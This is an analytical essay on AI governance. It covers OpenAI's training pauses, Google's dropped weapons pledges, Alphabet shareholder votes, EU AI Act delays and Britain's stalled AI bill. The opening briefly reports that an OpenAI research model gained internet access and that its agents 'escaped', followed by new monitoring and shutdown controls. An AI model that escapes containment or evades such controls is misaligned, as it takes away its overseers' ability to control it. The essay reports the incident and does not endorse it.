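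About three weeks after the largest run restarted, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

These pauses are some evidence that OpenAI does not simply match the least careful developer. It stopped without waiting for rivals to do the same, and later said the decision put it at a competitive disadvantage while asking for rules that would bind every laboratory, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitors. However, neither pause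 lasted much more than two weeks (though the largest run waited longer), and each followed a security failure that would have been embarrassing to ignore. The pauses are therefore little evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety required it to fall months behind.

### Practices without a new framework

By late 2026 OpenAI had described many new practices but does not appear to have published the rewritten framework. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives early guidelines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers research, use by staff, and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can stop a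 job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and a model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

Much of this is stricter than the 2025 framework. But describing a current practice doesn't commit a company to continuing it, and the company can change the practice without issuing a new version for critics to compare with the old one. The people who apply the rules can change too. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even a complete list of changes to the text would not have shown which account was correct.

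The law did not require OpenAI to justify its 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, but it may require a justification for the next one. Under California's SB 53, OpenAI must now justify any material modification of its safety framework. It is unclear how this applies to a company with two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to address the legal requirements. If only the second document counts under the law, OpenAI could weaken the first without having to give a reason.

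### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google first published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance technology that violated "internationally accepted norms", technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

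On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not mention that Google had removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance.

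Their argument gives some support to dropping the pledge on weapons. If democratic countries need the best AI to defend themselves, a leading developer that refuses all weapons work might leave them weaker. The argument would be stronger if Google had shown that other companies could not meet the need. It also supports a narrower change than the one Google made, such as allowing weapons work only for democratic governments. National security covers much more than weapons, and the 2018 principles already let Google work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

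The same argument does not justify dropping the pledge on surveillance. That pledge barred only surveillance that violates international norms, which a democracy that respects human rights should not need. If anything, the pledge marked a difference between democracies and the authoritarian governments they compete with, so Google's reasoning favors keeping it.

In 2018, Google named things it would not do. Under its new principles, it instead commits to a process of human oversight and due diligence aimed at conforming with principles of international law and human rights. Google could reply that this reference to international law and human rights makes the old pledge redundant. But an employee who objected to a surveillance contract could have quoted the old pledge, and would now have to argue that the company's review had been inadequate.

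Google's failure to mention its change is very unlikely to have been an oversight. Google removed a prominent section of a short public page, whereas OpenAI changed a few words deep in a technical document. The section had ended a famous dispute between Google and its staff, and Manyika and Hassabis must have known that readers would care. They may have kept quiet to avoid a bad headline, which is a common motive and doesn't make their argument about democracies insincere.

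Competition between companies, as well as between countries, probably mattered. OpenAI had removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $200 million is less than a thousandth of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so the contract alone would be a weak motive, though the wider defense market is far larger. The contract also doesn't show that Google wanted to build weapons, since the Pentagon buys AI for many other purposes.

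Google could restore the surveillance pledge without restoring the weapons pledge. By its published argument, this would not disadvantage democracies, so if Google refused, it would have to give a new reason.

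## Shareholder proposals on AI: the boards' reasons and the votes

Google's parent company, Alphabet, put ten shareholder proposals to a vote at its annual meeting in June 2026, four of them explicitly about AI. The board opposed all ten in writing, and all ten failed. Outsiders can learn more from these refusals than from most vetoes, because proponents sometimes publish a reply to the board and investors then vote.

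### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Most of these proposals are requests that aren't legally binding, though companies can feel pressure to take them seriously (Attanayake, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, 2026). Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a company generally has to include a proposal in its proxy materials unless the rule gives it a ground for exclusion (Morgan Lewis, *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Announces Major Changes to Rule 14a-8*, 2025). A company can exclude a proposal that would micromanage it, or one on a subject that shareholders have already voted on and shown little interest in. To return, a proposal needs 5 percent support after one vote, 15 percent after two and 25 percent after three (Grogan-Fenn, *Resolution Rejections*, 2026).

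Companies that wanted to exclude a proposal used to ask SEC staff whether they agreed that there were grounds to do so. In November 2025, the staff stopped answering nearly all such requests for the season ending in September 2026. Companies could still get a letter of no objection, based only on their own assurance. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) counted about 191 notices of exclusion, of which 158 received such a letter.

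The staff said that the autumn government shutdown had left them short of resources and that companies could already consult extensive guidance. Both reasons are plausible for a single season. But the staff offered to keep answering only requests about proposals that are improper under state law, a ground that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had suggested companies might use against non-binding proposals. Perhaps the staff made this exception because the existing guidance covered that ground least. In September 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8, arguing that it exceeds the commission's authority and intrudes on state law. The shutdown may well explain when the staff stopped answering other requests, but the commission's leaders also wanted a smaller federal role.

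After repeal, state law and each company's rules would determine whether AI proposals reach the ballot. The SEC also wants to abolish the notice of exempt solicitation, a filing that some proponents use to answer a board. Webb and Gambetta (2026) write in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* that lawsuits could delay the repeal.

### Amazon's seven exclusions

Amazon's ballot gives some idea of how much the SEC staff's review had mattered. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025. The staff agreed with the company on five, proponents withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and shareholders voted on none of them.

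If each of the seven proposals had had a one-in-three chance of reaching the ballot, as in 2025, there would have been only about a 6 percent chance that none did. But Amazon rejected two of them for lack of support in earlier votes, and Grogan-Fenn thinks the staff might well have agreed. For the other five, the chance that none reached the ballot would have been about 13 percent. The staff's withdrawal therefore probably kept one or two proposals off the ballot, though the numbers are too small to be certain.

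One of the seven concerned AI. A Baptist organization argued that Amazon's work for Israel and the US Department of Homeland Security might conflict with its principles for responsible AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS*, Amazon's lawyer replied that the proposal covered substantially the same subject as earlier ones. In 2024 the same group asked for a report on whether Amazon's technology contracts contribute to human rights violations, and its proposal won 16.8 percent of the vote. That share would be enough for a proposal to be resubmitted after two votes, but not after three.

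Anyone can check those percentages, but deciding whether two proposals have the same subject takes judgment, and this time SEC staff did not review Amazon's. Amazon also printed no statement opposing the proposal, so investors had no argument on the merits to assess. In April, five groups urged shareholders to remove four Amazon directors over the exclusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026).

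### Alphabet and the missing line in a charter

Alphabet let Proposal 12 reach the ballot. SHARE (2026), a Canadian shareholder group, filed it with two investment firms, Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension. They asked Alphabet to add oversight of AI, including its risks to human rights, to the charter of the board's audit committee, the public document that sets out the committee's duties. Alphabet had removed responsibility for overseeing civil and human rights from that charter in October 2025, eight months after Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance.

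Alphabet's board gave its reasons in the *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The proponents answered five days later in SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026).

| The board's reason | The proponents' reply |
|---|---|
| The full board oversees AI, and three committees deal with parts of it | No charter assigns the job, so shareholders can't be sure that anyone does it systematically |
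| Broad charters let committees be "nimble and flexible" | Written duties would still leave room to respond to new risks, and Microsoft and Meta have them |
| The directors are experts in technology and risk | No direct reply |
| Alphabet publishes yearly AI reports and technical details of its models | These describe the company's operations, not the board's oversight |

The board's claim that it already oversees AI is probably true, since it would be strange if Alphabet's directors did not discuss AI. If they already do this work, adding a sentence to a charter would take almost no effort, and the board did not claim otherwise. Flexibility is the only reason it gave that could justify refusing such a small request.

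That reason partly undermines the first. A written duty that restricted the board would add something to current practice, because directors could not drop it without amending a public document. They may sincerely want to keep that freedom, but they had just used it to remove human rights from a charter, which was what worried the proponents. The board did not explain what the old wording, in force since 2020, had prevented it from doing.

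According to SHARE, Microsoft's charters give a standing committee oversight of responsible AI, and Meta's do the same for generative AI. SHARE also cites a Glass Lewis finding that 63 percent of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, had assigned AI to a specific committee. A large AI company can evidently operate with such an arrangement, but neither side offered evidence on whether it makes the company's products safer.

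In its argument about expertise, the board emphasized Alphabet's co-founders and chief executive. All three understand the technology, but the chief executive runs the company that the board is supposed to oversee, and Alphabet doesn't count any of them as independent directors. Their knowledge is a reason to consult them, but it does little to show that a committee of independent directors needs no formal duty.

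The board also pointed to its new Risk and Compliance Committee, which handles risks related to AI "as needed". It did not mention that, according to SHARE, Alphabet created the committee after settling a shareholder lawsuit over alleged anticompetitive behavior. The committee's creation is not evidence that the directors were responding to AI risks, though it could still do good work on them. It met once in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), but it existed for less than three months of that year.

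The proposal also had a weakness, since it gave the duty to the audit committee, which had already met thirteen times in 2025. The new committee was a more natural choice. The board made this objection only indirectly, by listing what each committee does. In its reply to the board, SHARE calls for formal duties in "relevant committee charters", which is broader and more sensible than the text on the ballot. The choice of committee is a good reason to reject the exact wording of Proposal 12, but the board could still have given the duty to the new committee.

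Public records do not show whether the directors had an unstated motive. A company that has just settled a shareholder lawsuit might understandably prefer vague charters, because future plaintiffs could quote any duties it wrote down, but nobody has produced evidence that this influenced the decision.

### When "we already do this" is an answer

Alphabet's board pointed to the company's existing practices in most of its opposing statements. In five of the ten, it wrote that the requested report was "not necessary and would not provide additional useful information to our shareholders". One of these five proposals came from environmental investors who wanted more detail on climate goals, and another came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, which objected to how YouTube moderates content. This is therefore a stock reason, and its merit depends on whether the company already does what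 the proposal requests.

The board's answer to Proposal 6, which asked for a report on water use and AI or any existing analysis of it, was fairly good. Alphabet already publishes water figures for each data center. The figures do not estimate the financial risk of shortages, which the proponents wanted, but an investor could learn much of what the proposal sought from them.

Proposal 13 asked the board to commission an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do about false information from its AI products. The board replied with a long description of the company's own work. Alphabet's testers had completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which they tried to make its systems misbehave, and the company had developed hidden watermarks for AI-generated content. These are real precautions, but describing them doesn't show that an outside assessment is unnecessary, because they are what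 the assessor would have examined.

The board mentioned external testing and named three independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. This is the most relevant part of its answer, because an earlier outside assessment might make another redundant. But the board did not report any findings from them about false information. It also did not respond to the proponents' main statistic, a finding by the ratings company NewsGuard that Google's Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17 percent of the time. The board conceded that its models sometimes make mistakes and named the tests it uses to measure accuracy, but it gave no scores.

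A better reply would have been that the assessment might achieve little. Under the proposal, the board would have chosen the assessor and published only a summary, so a company that wanted a flattering result might have been able to get one. The board would have had difficulty making this argument, because it would have been suggesting that it might do so itself.

Proposal 14, by contrast, only asked Alphabet to write its own report on the risks of using other people's data improperly in AI, the steps it takes against them, and how it measures whether those steps work. The board answered part of this request by writing that Alphabet tracks the origin of the data behind its AI systems and lets publishers opt out of having their sites used for training. But it did not explain how the company measures success, and it never mentioned copyright, one of the proponents' main concerns. It called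 the company's records "auditable" without saying whether anyone outside the company had audited them.

Alphabet's existing practice therefore only partly answered Proposal 14 and barely answered Proposal 13. Yet the board expressed about the same confidence in both cases. It did not argue in either case that the work would cost too much, which would have been hard to believe of a company that earned $132 billion in 2025.

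### Taking out the founders' votes

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control more than half of the company's votes, so they could have defeated Proposal 12 on their own. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Insiders own nearly all the Class B shares, which have 8.36 billion votes in total.

Holders of 12.95 billion votes took part in the meeting. About 0.58 billion of these did not count on shareholder proposals, because they belonged to brokers' clients who had given no instructions. That left 12.37 billion, and 461 million of them, or 3.73 percent, supported Proposal 12. Alphabet does not publish results by class, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates outside support by assuming that every Class B vote went against the proposal:

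461 million ÷ (12.37 billion − 8.36 billion) = 11.5 percent.

If the uninstructed votes are also counted, the figure falls to about 10 percent. The assumption about Class B is also the most favorable to the proponents, because support among everyone else would have been lower if some insiders had stayed away or voted for the proposal. Nearly nine in ten outside votes did not support Proposal 12, so it would have lost even without the founders' votes.

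| Proposal | Official support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 7: one vote for every share | 31.10% | 95.9% |
| 14: report on data used in AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| 13: outside assessment of AI misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| 12: AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| 6: report on water use and AI | 1.50% | 4.6% |

The founders' votes did decide the result on Proposal 7, which asked Alphabet to give every share one vote. Outsiders held only about 32 percent of the votes, so no proposal that the insiders opposed could have done much better than the 31.10 percent Proposal 7 received. If each Class B share had carried one vote instead of ten, and all Class B holders had voted against the proposal, it would have passed with about 79 percent. Under the same assumptions, Proposal 12 would have received about 9.5 percent.

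The founders' votes may still keep a similar proposal off Alphabet's next ballot. Proposal 12's official support was below the 5 percent that a proposal needs to return after one vote, so Alphabet could exclude a similar one under the present rule. Without the Class B votes, Proposal 12 would have easily passed that threshold. SHARE could otherwise have submitted a version that named the Risk and Compliance Committee, which would have removed the best objection to the proposal and tested whether the board had others.

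### Why support has fallen

Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, calculates that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. It concludes that investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proponent has identified a clear problem and offered a sensible solution. It also suggests that some investors in Alphabet may have worried about overloading audit committees.

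The latest fall in average support is smaller than it looks, because the averages cover different proposals each year. Support hardly changed for proposals that were resubmitted. Support for the proposal on data used in AI went from 12.4 to 12.3 percent at Alphabet and from 9.9 to 10.2 percent at Meta. At Amazon, support for a proposal on data centers and climate targets fell from 20.1 to 18.4 percent. Another proposal at Amazon, for a workers' council on AI, received 0.001 percent. It apparently did not appear in Amazon's proxy materials, so most investors, voting in advance, would have had no chance to support it. If there were ten AI proposals in the 2026 average, leaving this one out would raise the figure from 7.6 to 8.4 percent.

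Insiders' extra votes also distort comparisons between companies. At Amazon, which has no ten-vote shares, a proposal on data centers and climate received 18.4 percent support. Glass Lewis reports 7.4 percent for a similar proposal at Alphabet, but that figure would be about 22.6 percent without the ten-vote Class B shares.

None of this explains the much larger drop between 2024 and 2025, for which Glass Lewis gives no matched results. Some of that drop may have had little to do with AI. In February 2025 the SEC changed its guidance in a way that made large investors more cautious about pressing management. Zepralka and colleagues think this may also have affected how those investors vote, and found that the share of all shareholder proposals winning a majority fell between 2025 and 2026 too.

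Glass Lewis's explanation does fit Proposal 12. Almost half of the American investors in a Glass Lewis survey cited by SHARE wanted boards to put AI oversight into a committee charter or similar document. Only about 11.5 percent of outside votes at Alphabet supported doing so. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey didn't weight investors by the number of shares they own. But the gap suggests that many investors who liked the idea either disliked this version of it or trusted Alphabet's board to manage without it.

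### Investors' interests and the public's

Proponents know they have to appeal to investors. Proposal 12 was about the human rights of people who use Alphabet's products, yet SHARE's reply to the board relies heavily on fines, settlements and "long-term shareholder value". An investor who found that financial case weak could vote against the proposal without doubting that users needed protection.

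A measure can cost a company more than it saves and still benefit the public, as in the power-grid example. The outside assessment in Proposal 13 could be one, since much of the benefit might go to people whom Alphabet's AI products would otherwise have defamed or misled. In that case, investors who cared only about Alphabet's profits would have reason to vote against it.

Shareholders can also favor measures that do more for a company than for the public. Proposal 14 won more support than any other AI proposal at Alphabet, and its proponents warned of lawsuits, regulators and damage to the company's reputation. A report that helped Alphabet avoid lawsuits would be worth money to shareholders even if it changed nothing for the people whose data the company had used.

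Large funds, however, own shares in hundreds of companies. If false AI answers damaged some of those companies, a fund might gain overall from an assessment that cost Alphabet money. But it would still have no financial reason to count harm that didn't affect its investments, such as a chatbot falsely accusing a private citizen of a crime.

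## Withdrawals, delays and refusals to sign in Europe and internationally

Public bodies often explain a rejection by pointing to an obstacle, such as a disagreement between governments or an unfinished technical standard. Drafts, consultations and dated statements can show whether the obstacle existed and what the body knew about it at the time. But even a real obstacle is a poor excuse if the body created it, or could have removed it and didn't try.

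### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes its two main provisions. A court could order a company to hand over technical documents once a claimant had shown the claim was plausible. If the claimant then proved the rest of the case, the court would presume that the company's fault had caused the harm, unless the company showed otherwise.

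On February 11, 2025, the European Commission listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. It gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and promised to assess whether to try again in another form, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*.

Some members of the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal "unnecessary and premature", while others still wanted common liability rules, but nobody had yet tested whether they could settle their differences. Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator, had started work on the rules in the same month as the withdrawal, which he called a "strategic mistake", as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The Commission had made some effort to save the proposal. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, in July 2024 it sent lawmakers an updated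 text that matched the finished AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

The Commission kept other proposals on which governments had failed to agree for much longer. The Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), the annexes to the same work program, lists as still pending a regulation on trade with northern Cyprus from 2004, a financial transaction tax from 2013 and a plan to end seasonal clock changes from 2018. The liability proposal was less than two and a half years old, and for much of that time lawmakers were busy with the AI Act that it was meant to accompany. The Commission must therefore have had some reason besides the lack of agreement for withdrawing it.

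The Commission may have thought the proposal too weak to be worth more effort. Verfassungsblog describes vague thresholds, such as a presumption that would apply to lower-risk systems only if the court found causation "excessively difficult" to prove, and notes that the text left the definition of fault to national law. These would have been respectable reasons, but the Commission didn't give them. It was also trying to simplify EU law. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) calls the decision a surprise and counts 37 withdrawn proposals in all.

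American pressure is another possible reason. US Vice President JD Vance had criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris just before the announcement. According to Verfassungsblog, this may have influenced the Commission, but the proposal's prospects were already poor. Officials take much longer than a day to write a program covering all EU legislation, so the speech alone probably didn't cause the withdrawal, though the US government's general view was already known.

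The withdrawal affected some victims much more than others. The EU's revised product liability rules now cover software, so people injured by an AI system can use them. But the rules exclude purely financial losses and violations of personality rights, which leaves out someone who loses a job offer because of biased software. The Commission would have to produce evidence for its forecast of deadlock only if the Parliament or the Council took it to court.

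### "The standards are not ready"

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls access to essential services. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The main published reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

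The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems, and standards turn these into measurements and tests. Companies may comply in other ways, but following an officially recognized standard gives them a legal presumption that they have met the requirement. Without standards, a careful company could spend heavily on a system and later learn that regulators wanted something else. The lack of standards was therefore a real obstacle, though it made compliance riskier and more expensive rather than impossible.

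CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, write the standards at the Commission's request. Their joint AI committee consists of experts sent by the national bodies, many of whom work for companies that the standards will affect.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for the standards by April 2025 |
| December 2023 | The Parliament and the Council agree on the content of the AI Act |
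| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| April 2025 | The deadline passes without the standards |
| July 2025 | The Commission turns down companies that want a two-year delay |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes a delay |
| July 24, 2026 | The EU publishes the Omnibus, nine days before the duties were due |

The Commission bears much of the blame for the late standards. It set the deadline before lawmakers had agreed on what the standards had to cover. The committee had only about nine months to meet it after the AI Act entered into force, whereas European standards commonly take around three years, partly because the national delegations have to reach a consensus. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The AI Act required it to publish them by February 2026, but Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that they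 were still drafts when the EU published the Omnibus.

If standards are late, the AI Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" that give companies the same legal presumption as the standards would. The Commission does not appear to have done so for the high-risk duties. Perhaps it lacked the engineers or expected its own specifications to take just as long, but it should have explained this, much as the road safety agency NHTSA should have explained why it didn't simply require airbags. CEN and CENELEC did more about the delay, shortening their procedures in October 2025 in the hope of having the main standards available by the end of 2026.

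The length of the delay fits the stated reason well. Under the original plan, companies would have had about 15 months between receiving the standards and having to comply. To have the same amount of time before the new deadline of December 2027, they would have needed the standards by September 2026. The 16-month postponement is slightly shorter than the delay to the standards themselves, which would be about 20 months if they arrived at the end of 2026 as planned. If the Commission had been using the standards as a pretext for weakening the law, it could have asked for a much longer postponement, and companies had asked for two years.

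The stated reason doesn't cover everything the Omnibus postponed, however. Under the AI Act, employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and some organizations must assess how a system could affect people's rights. Neither duty needs a technical standard. The Act already names software for screening applicants and evaluating workers as high-risk, which weakens any claim by an employer that it had to wait for the guidelines to learn whether its software counted. Lawmakers could have kept these duties on schedule and postponed only the technical ones.

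Lawmakers also stopped tying the length of the delay to the reason for it. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have started the duties for stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the final law has fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these more easily, and late standards cannot extend the delay. But even if the standards had come early, the public would still have had to wait until December 2027 for the duties to apply.

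The Omnibus gave companies more than a 16-month delay, because it also moved the cutoff for an exemption. The AI Act generally exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply eventually. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay exempt for years, while under the old dates it would have had to comply from the start. Late standards are a reason to give that tool's maker more time, but not to exempt the tool indefinitely. Lawmakers could have kept August 2026 as the cutoff and given systems released after that until December 2027 to comply.

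The timing is harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* mentions a request for a delay from Mistral and other European companies. The Commission refused it in July 2025, when the standards were already overdue, then proposed a delay itself four months later. By then it had learned that the standards would slip well into 2026, but it had also come under more pressure from industry and Washington. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said in June that postponement was possible if the standards weren't ready, so the Commission didn't invent this reason in November. The final law also adds new prohibited practices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, so it isn't purely a concession to industry. The Commission's reason was probably sincere, and it justified most of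 the delay to the technical duties, but it doesn't justify the wider exemption or the delay to duties that needed no standard.

### What the standards committees don't publish

Outsiders can't tell whether anyone on the European committee deliberately slowed the work down. The public can't see the committee's working drafts. When a draft is ready for comment, each country's standards body collects comments, but CEN and CENELEC don't generally publish them or the committee's replies. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public should have free access to certain finished standards because they form part of EU law, but the ruling didn't cover the committees' discussions.

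Suppose a delegate proposes that makers of hiring software test it separately on older applicants, but the final standard contains no such test. The committee might have found that employers rarely hold the data needed to run it, or delegates from software companies might have blocked it because it would cost those companies money. The finished standard would be the same either way, and outsiders might never learn of the proposal. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. That makes the second explanation possible but doesn't show that delegates blocked the test, and such people also often know the most about how the systems work.

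The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023, through a series of public drafts and posted the comments it received. Readers can often identify which proposals NIST rejected by comparing those comments with the final text. But NIST doesn't have to explain its rejections for voluntary guidance like this, so readers have to guess at the reasons.

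European committees could publish more without much extra work, because the standard form for comments already has a column for the committee's response to each one. If they published the forms, outsiders could see which safety proposals failed and on what grounds. Some experts might speak less frankly if their employers' competitors could read their comments, but committees could remove the names and still publish the reasons.

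### Meta and the code of practice

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Thirteen independent experts wrote it to give signatories legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

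Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" (quoted in Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also said that some of its measures go far beyond the AI Act, and that the code would slow down AI in Europe.

The complaint about uncertainty is odd, because the AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs. By refusing, Meta gave up the clearest way to show regulators that it complies, and will have to find another. The claim that the code exceeds the law is more promising, since anyone could check it by comparing a measure in the code with the relevant article of the Act. But Kaplan didn't name a measure to compare.

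OpenAI and Google both signed the code, although Google had said publicly that parts of it went beyond existing copyright law and might slow Europe down. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions overreach. So a company with Meta's complaints could sign anyway, or sign only the parts it accepted. Because Meta refused all three chapters, outsiders can't tell which one it found unacceptable.

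Unlike OpenAI and Google, Meta had built its AI strategy around models that anyone could download and modify. That difference might matter, because a developer has less control over risks after releasing a model like that. But Mistral signed the code even though it also lets people download many of its models and had just asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act.

Kaplan's statement began with "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", which is an objection to European regulation in general. Meta had been critical throughout the drafting, so the objection was probably sincere, and it probably explains the refusal better than any particular fault in the code. Meta could still make its narrower argument convincing by publishing the changes it requested from the experts and identifying which of the rejected ones concerned duties outside the AI Act.

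### The Paris statement

In February 2025, 61 countries including France, China and India signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The United States and Britain did not sign it.

The American government gave no reasons for not signing, as the Law Gazette noted. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions reports that American officials disliked the wording, which was said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vance warned in his speech that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. That is a poor argument against this statement, which was not binding and so was very unlikely to do such harm. But the speech is consistent with President Trump's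 other decisions on AI, so it probably gives a fair idea of why his government did not sign.

Britain did give a reason, which a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. According to the letter, the Paris statement "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address harder questions of national security. This is a fair description, because the countries at the first of these summits, which Britain hosted in 2023, had warned of catastrophic harm from frontier models, and the Paris statement contained much less about such dangers.

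But vagueness is a weak reason to reject a statement that commits nobody to anything. Britain could have signed it and kept asking for something stronger, just as it signed two narrower agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity, at the same summit. It might reply that signing weak texts makes them normal. Testing that reply would require the negotiating drafts, which governments rarely publish, to see whether British officials proposed clearer wording on security and were refused.

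Many people suspected that Britain was simply following the United States. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. It is hard to believe that officials negotiating the same text didn't know the American position when the press was already reporting it. But even if they did know, that doesn't show that the American refusal caused the British one.

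In September 2026 a group of countries led by Finland called for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory steps before companies release new systems. This declaration was much closer to what Britain had found missing in Paris, yet Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported that Britain had not signed it. Britain had a different prime minister by then, Andy Burnham, who may have had other objections or wanted more time. Still, the failure to sign is some evidence that Britain's refusal in Paris was about more than weak wording.

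### Britain's deferred AI bill

On November 30, 2026, a committee of the House of Commons asked Burnham whether he would introduce a dedicated AI bill. He indicated that countries should first agree on common principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to get that agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, at the G20 summit in November 2027. The government has set no timetable for a bill.

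Britain had set this condition by July 2025, when Twycross wrote that the government still intended to legislate, but that "legislation must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". The obstacle is real, since no such agreement exists, and Burnham is trying to remove it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles for other countries to consider, including independent checks on developers, and promises draft international standards before the next G20 meeting.

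His chances are uncertain, however, because the G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member. *Rise to this moment* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Trump rejected the kind of global rules Britain was seeking. If Trump keeps to that position, waiting for an agreement could postpone a British law indefinitely.

As with a state that waits for Congress, waiting makes sense only if a British law would get in the way of the agreement, perhaps by provoking Washington before the talks began. But Britain is already seeking powers over American companies. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the government's October proposal to add a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is evidence that Burnham isn't using diplomacy as an excuse to do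 nothing. It also makes the stated reason for waiting harder to accept, because if the government can seek broad powers through a cybersecurity bill, it could seek them through an AI bill, where members of Parliament could debate them properly.

Twelve days before the hearing, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in British law that such a bill might fill. For example, the government has no general legal right of access to AI models and no power to stop a dangerous one. Britain could close both gaps without any other country's consent, though a company might respond by keeping its models out of the British market. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had called for immediate action. In its reply on November 20, the government emphasized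 the role of existing regulators, which is a different reason for not having a bill.

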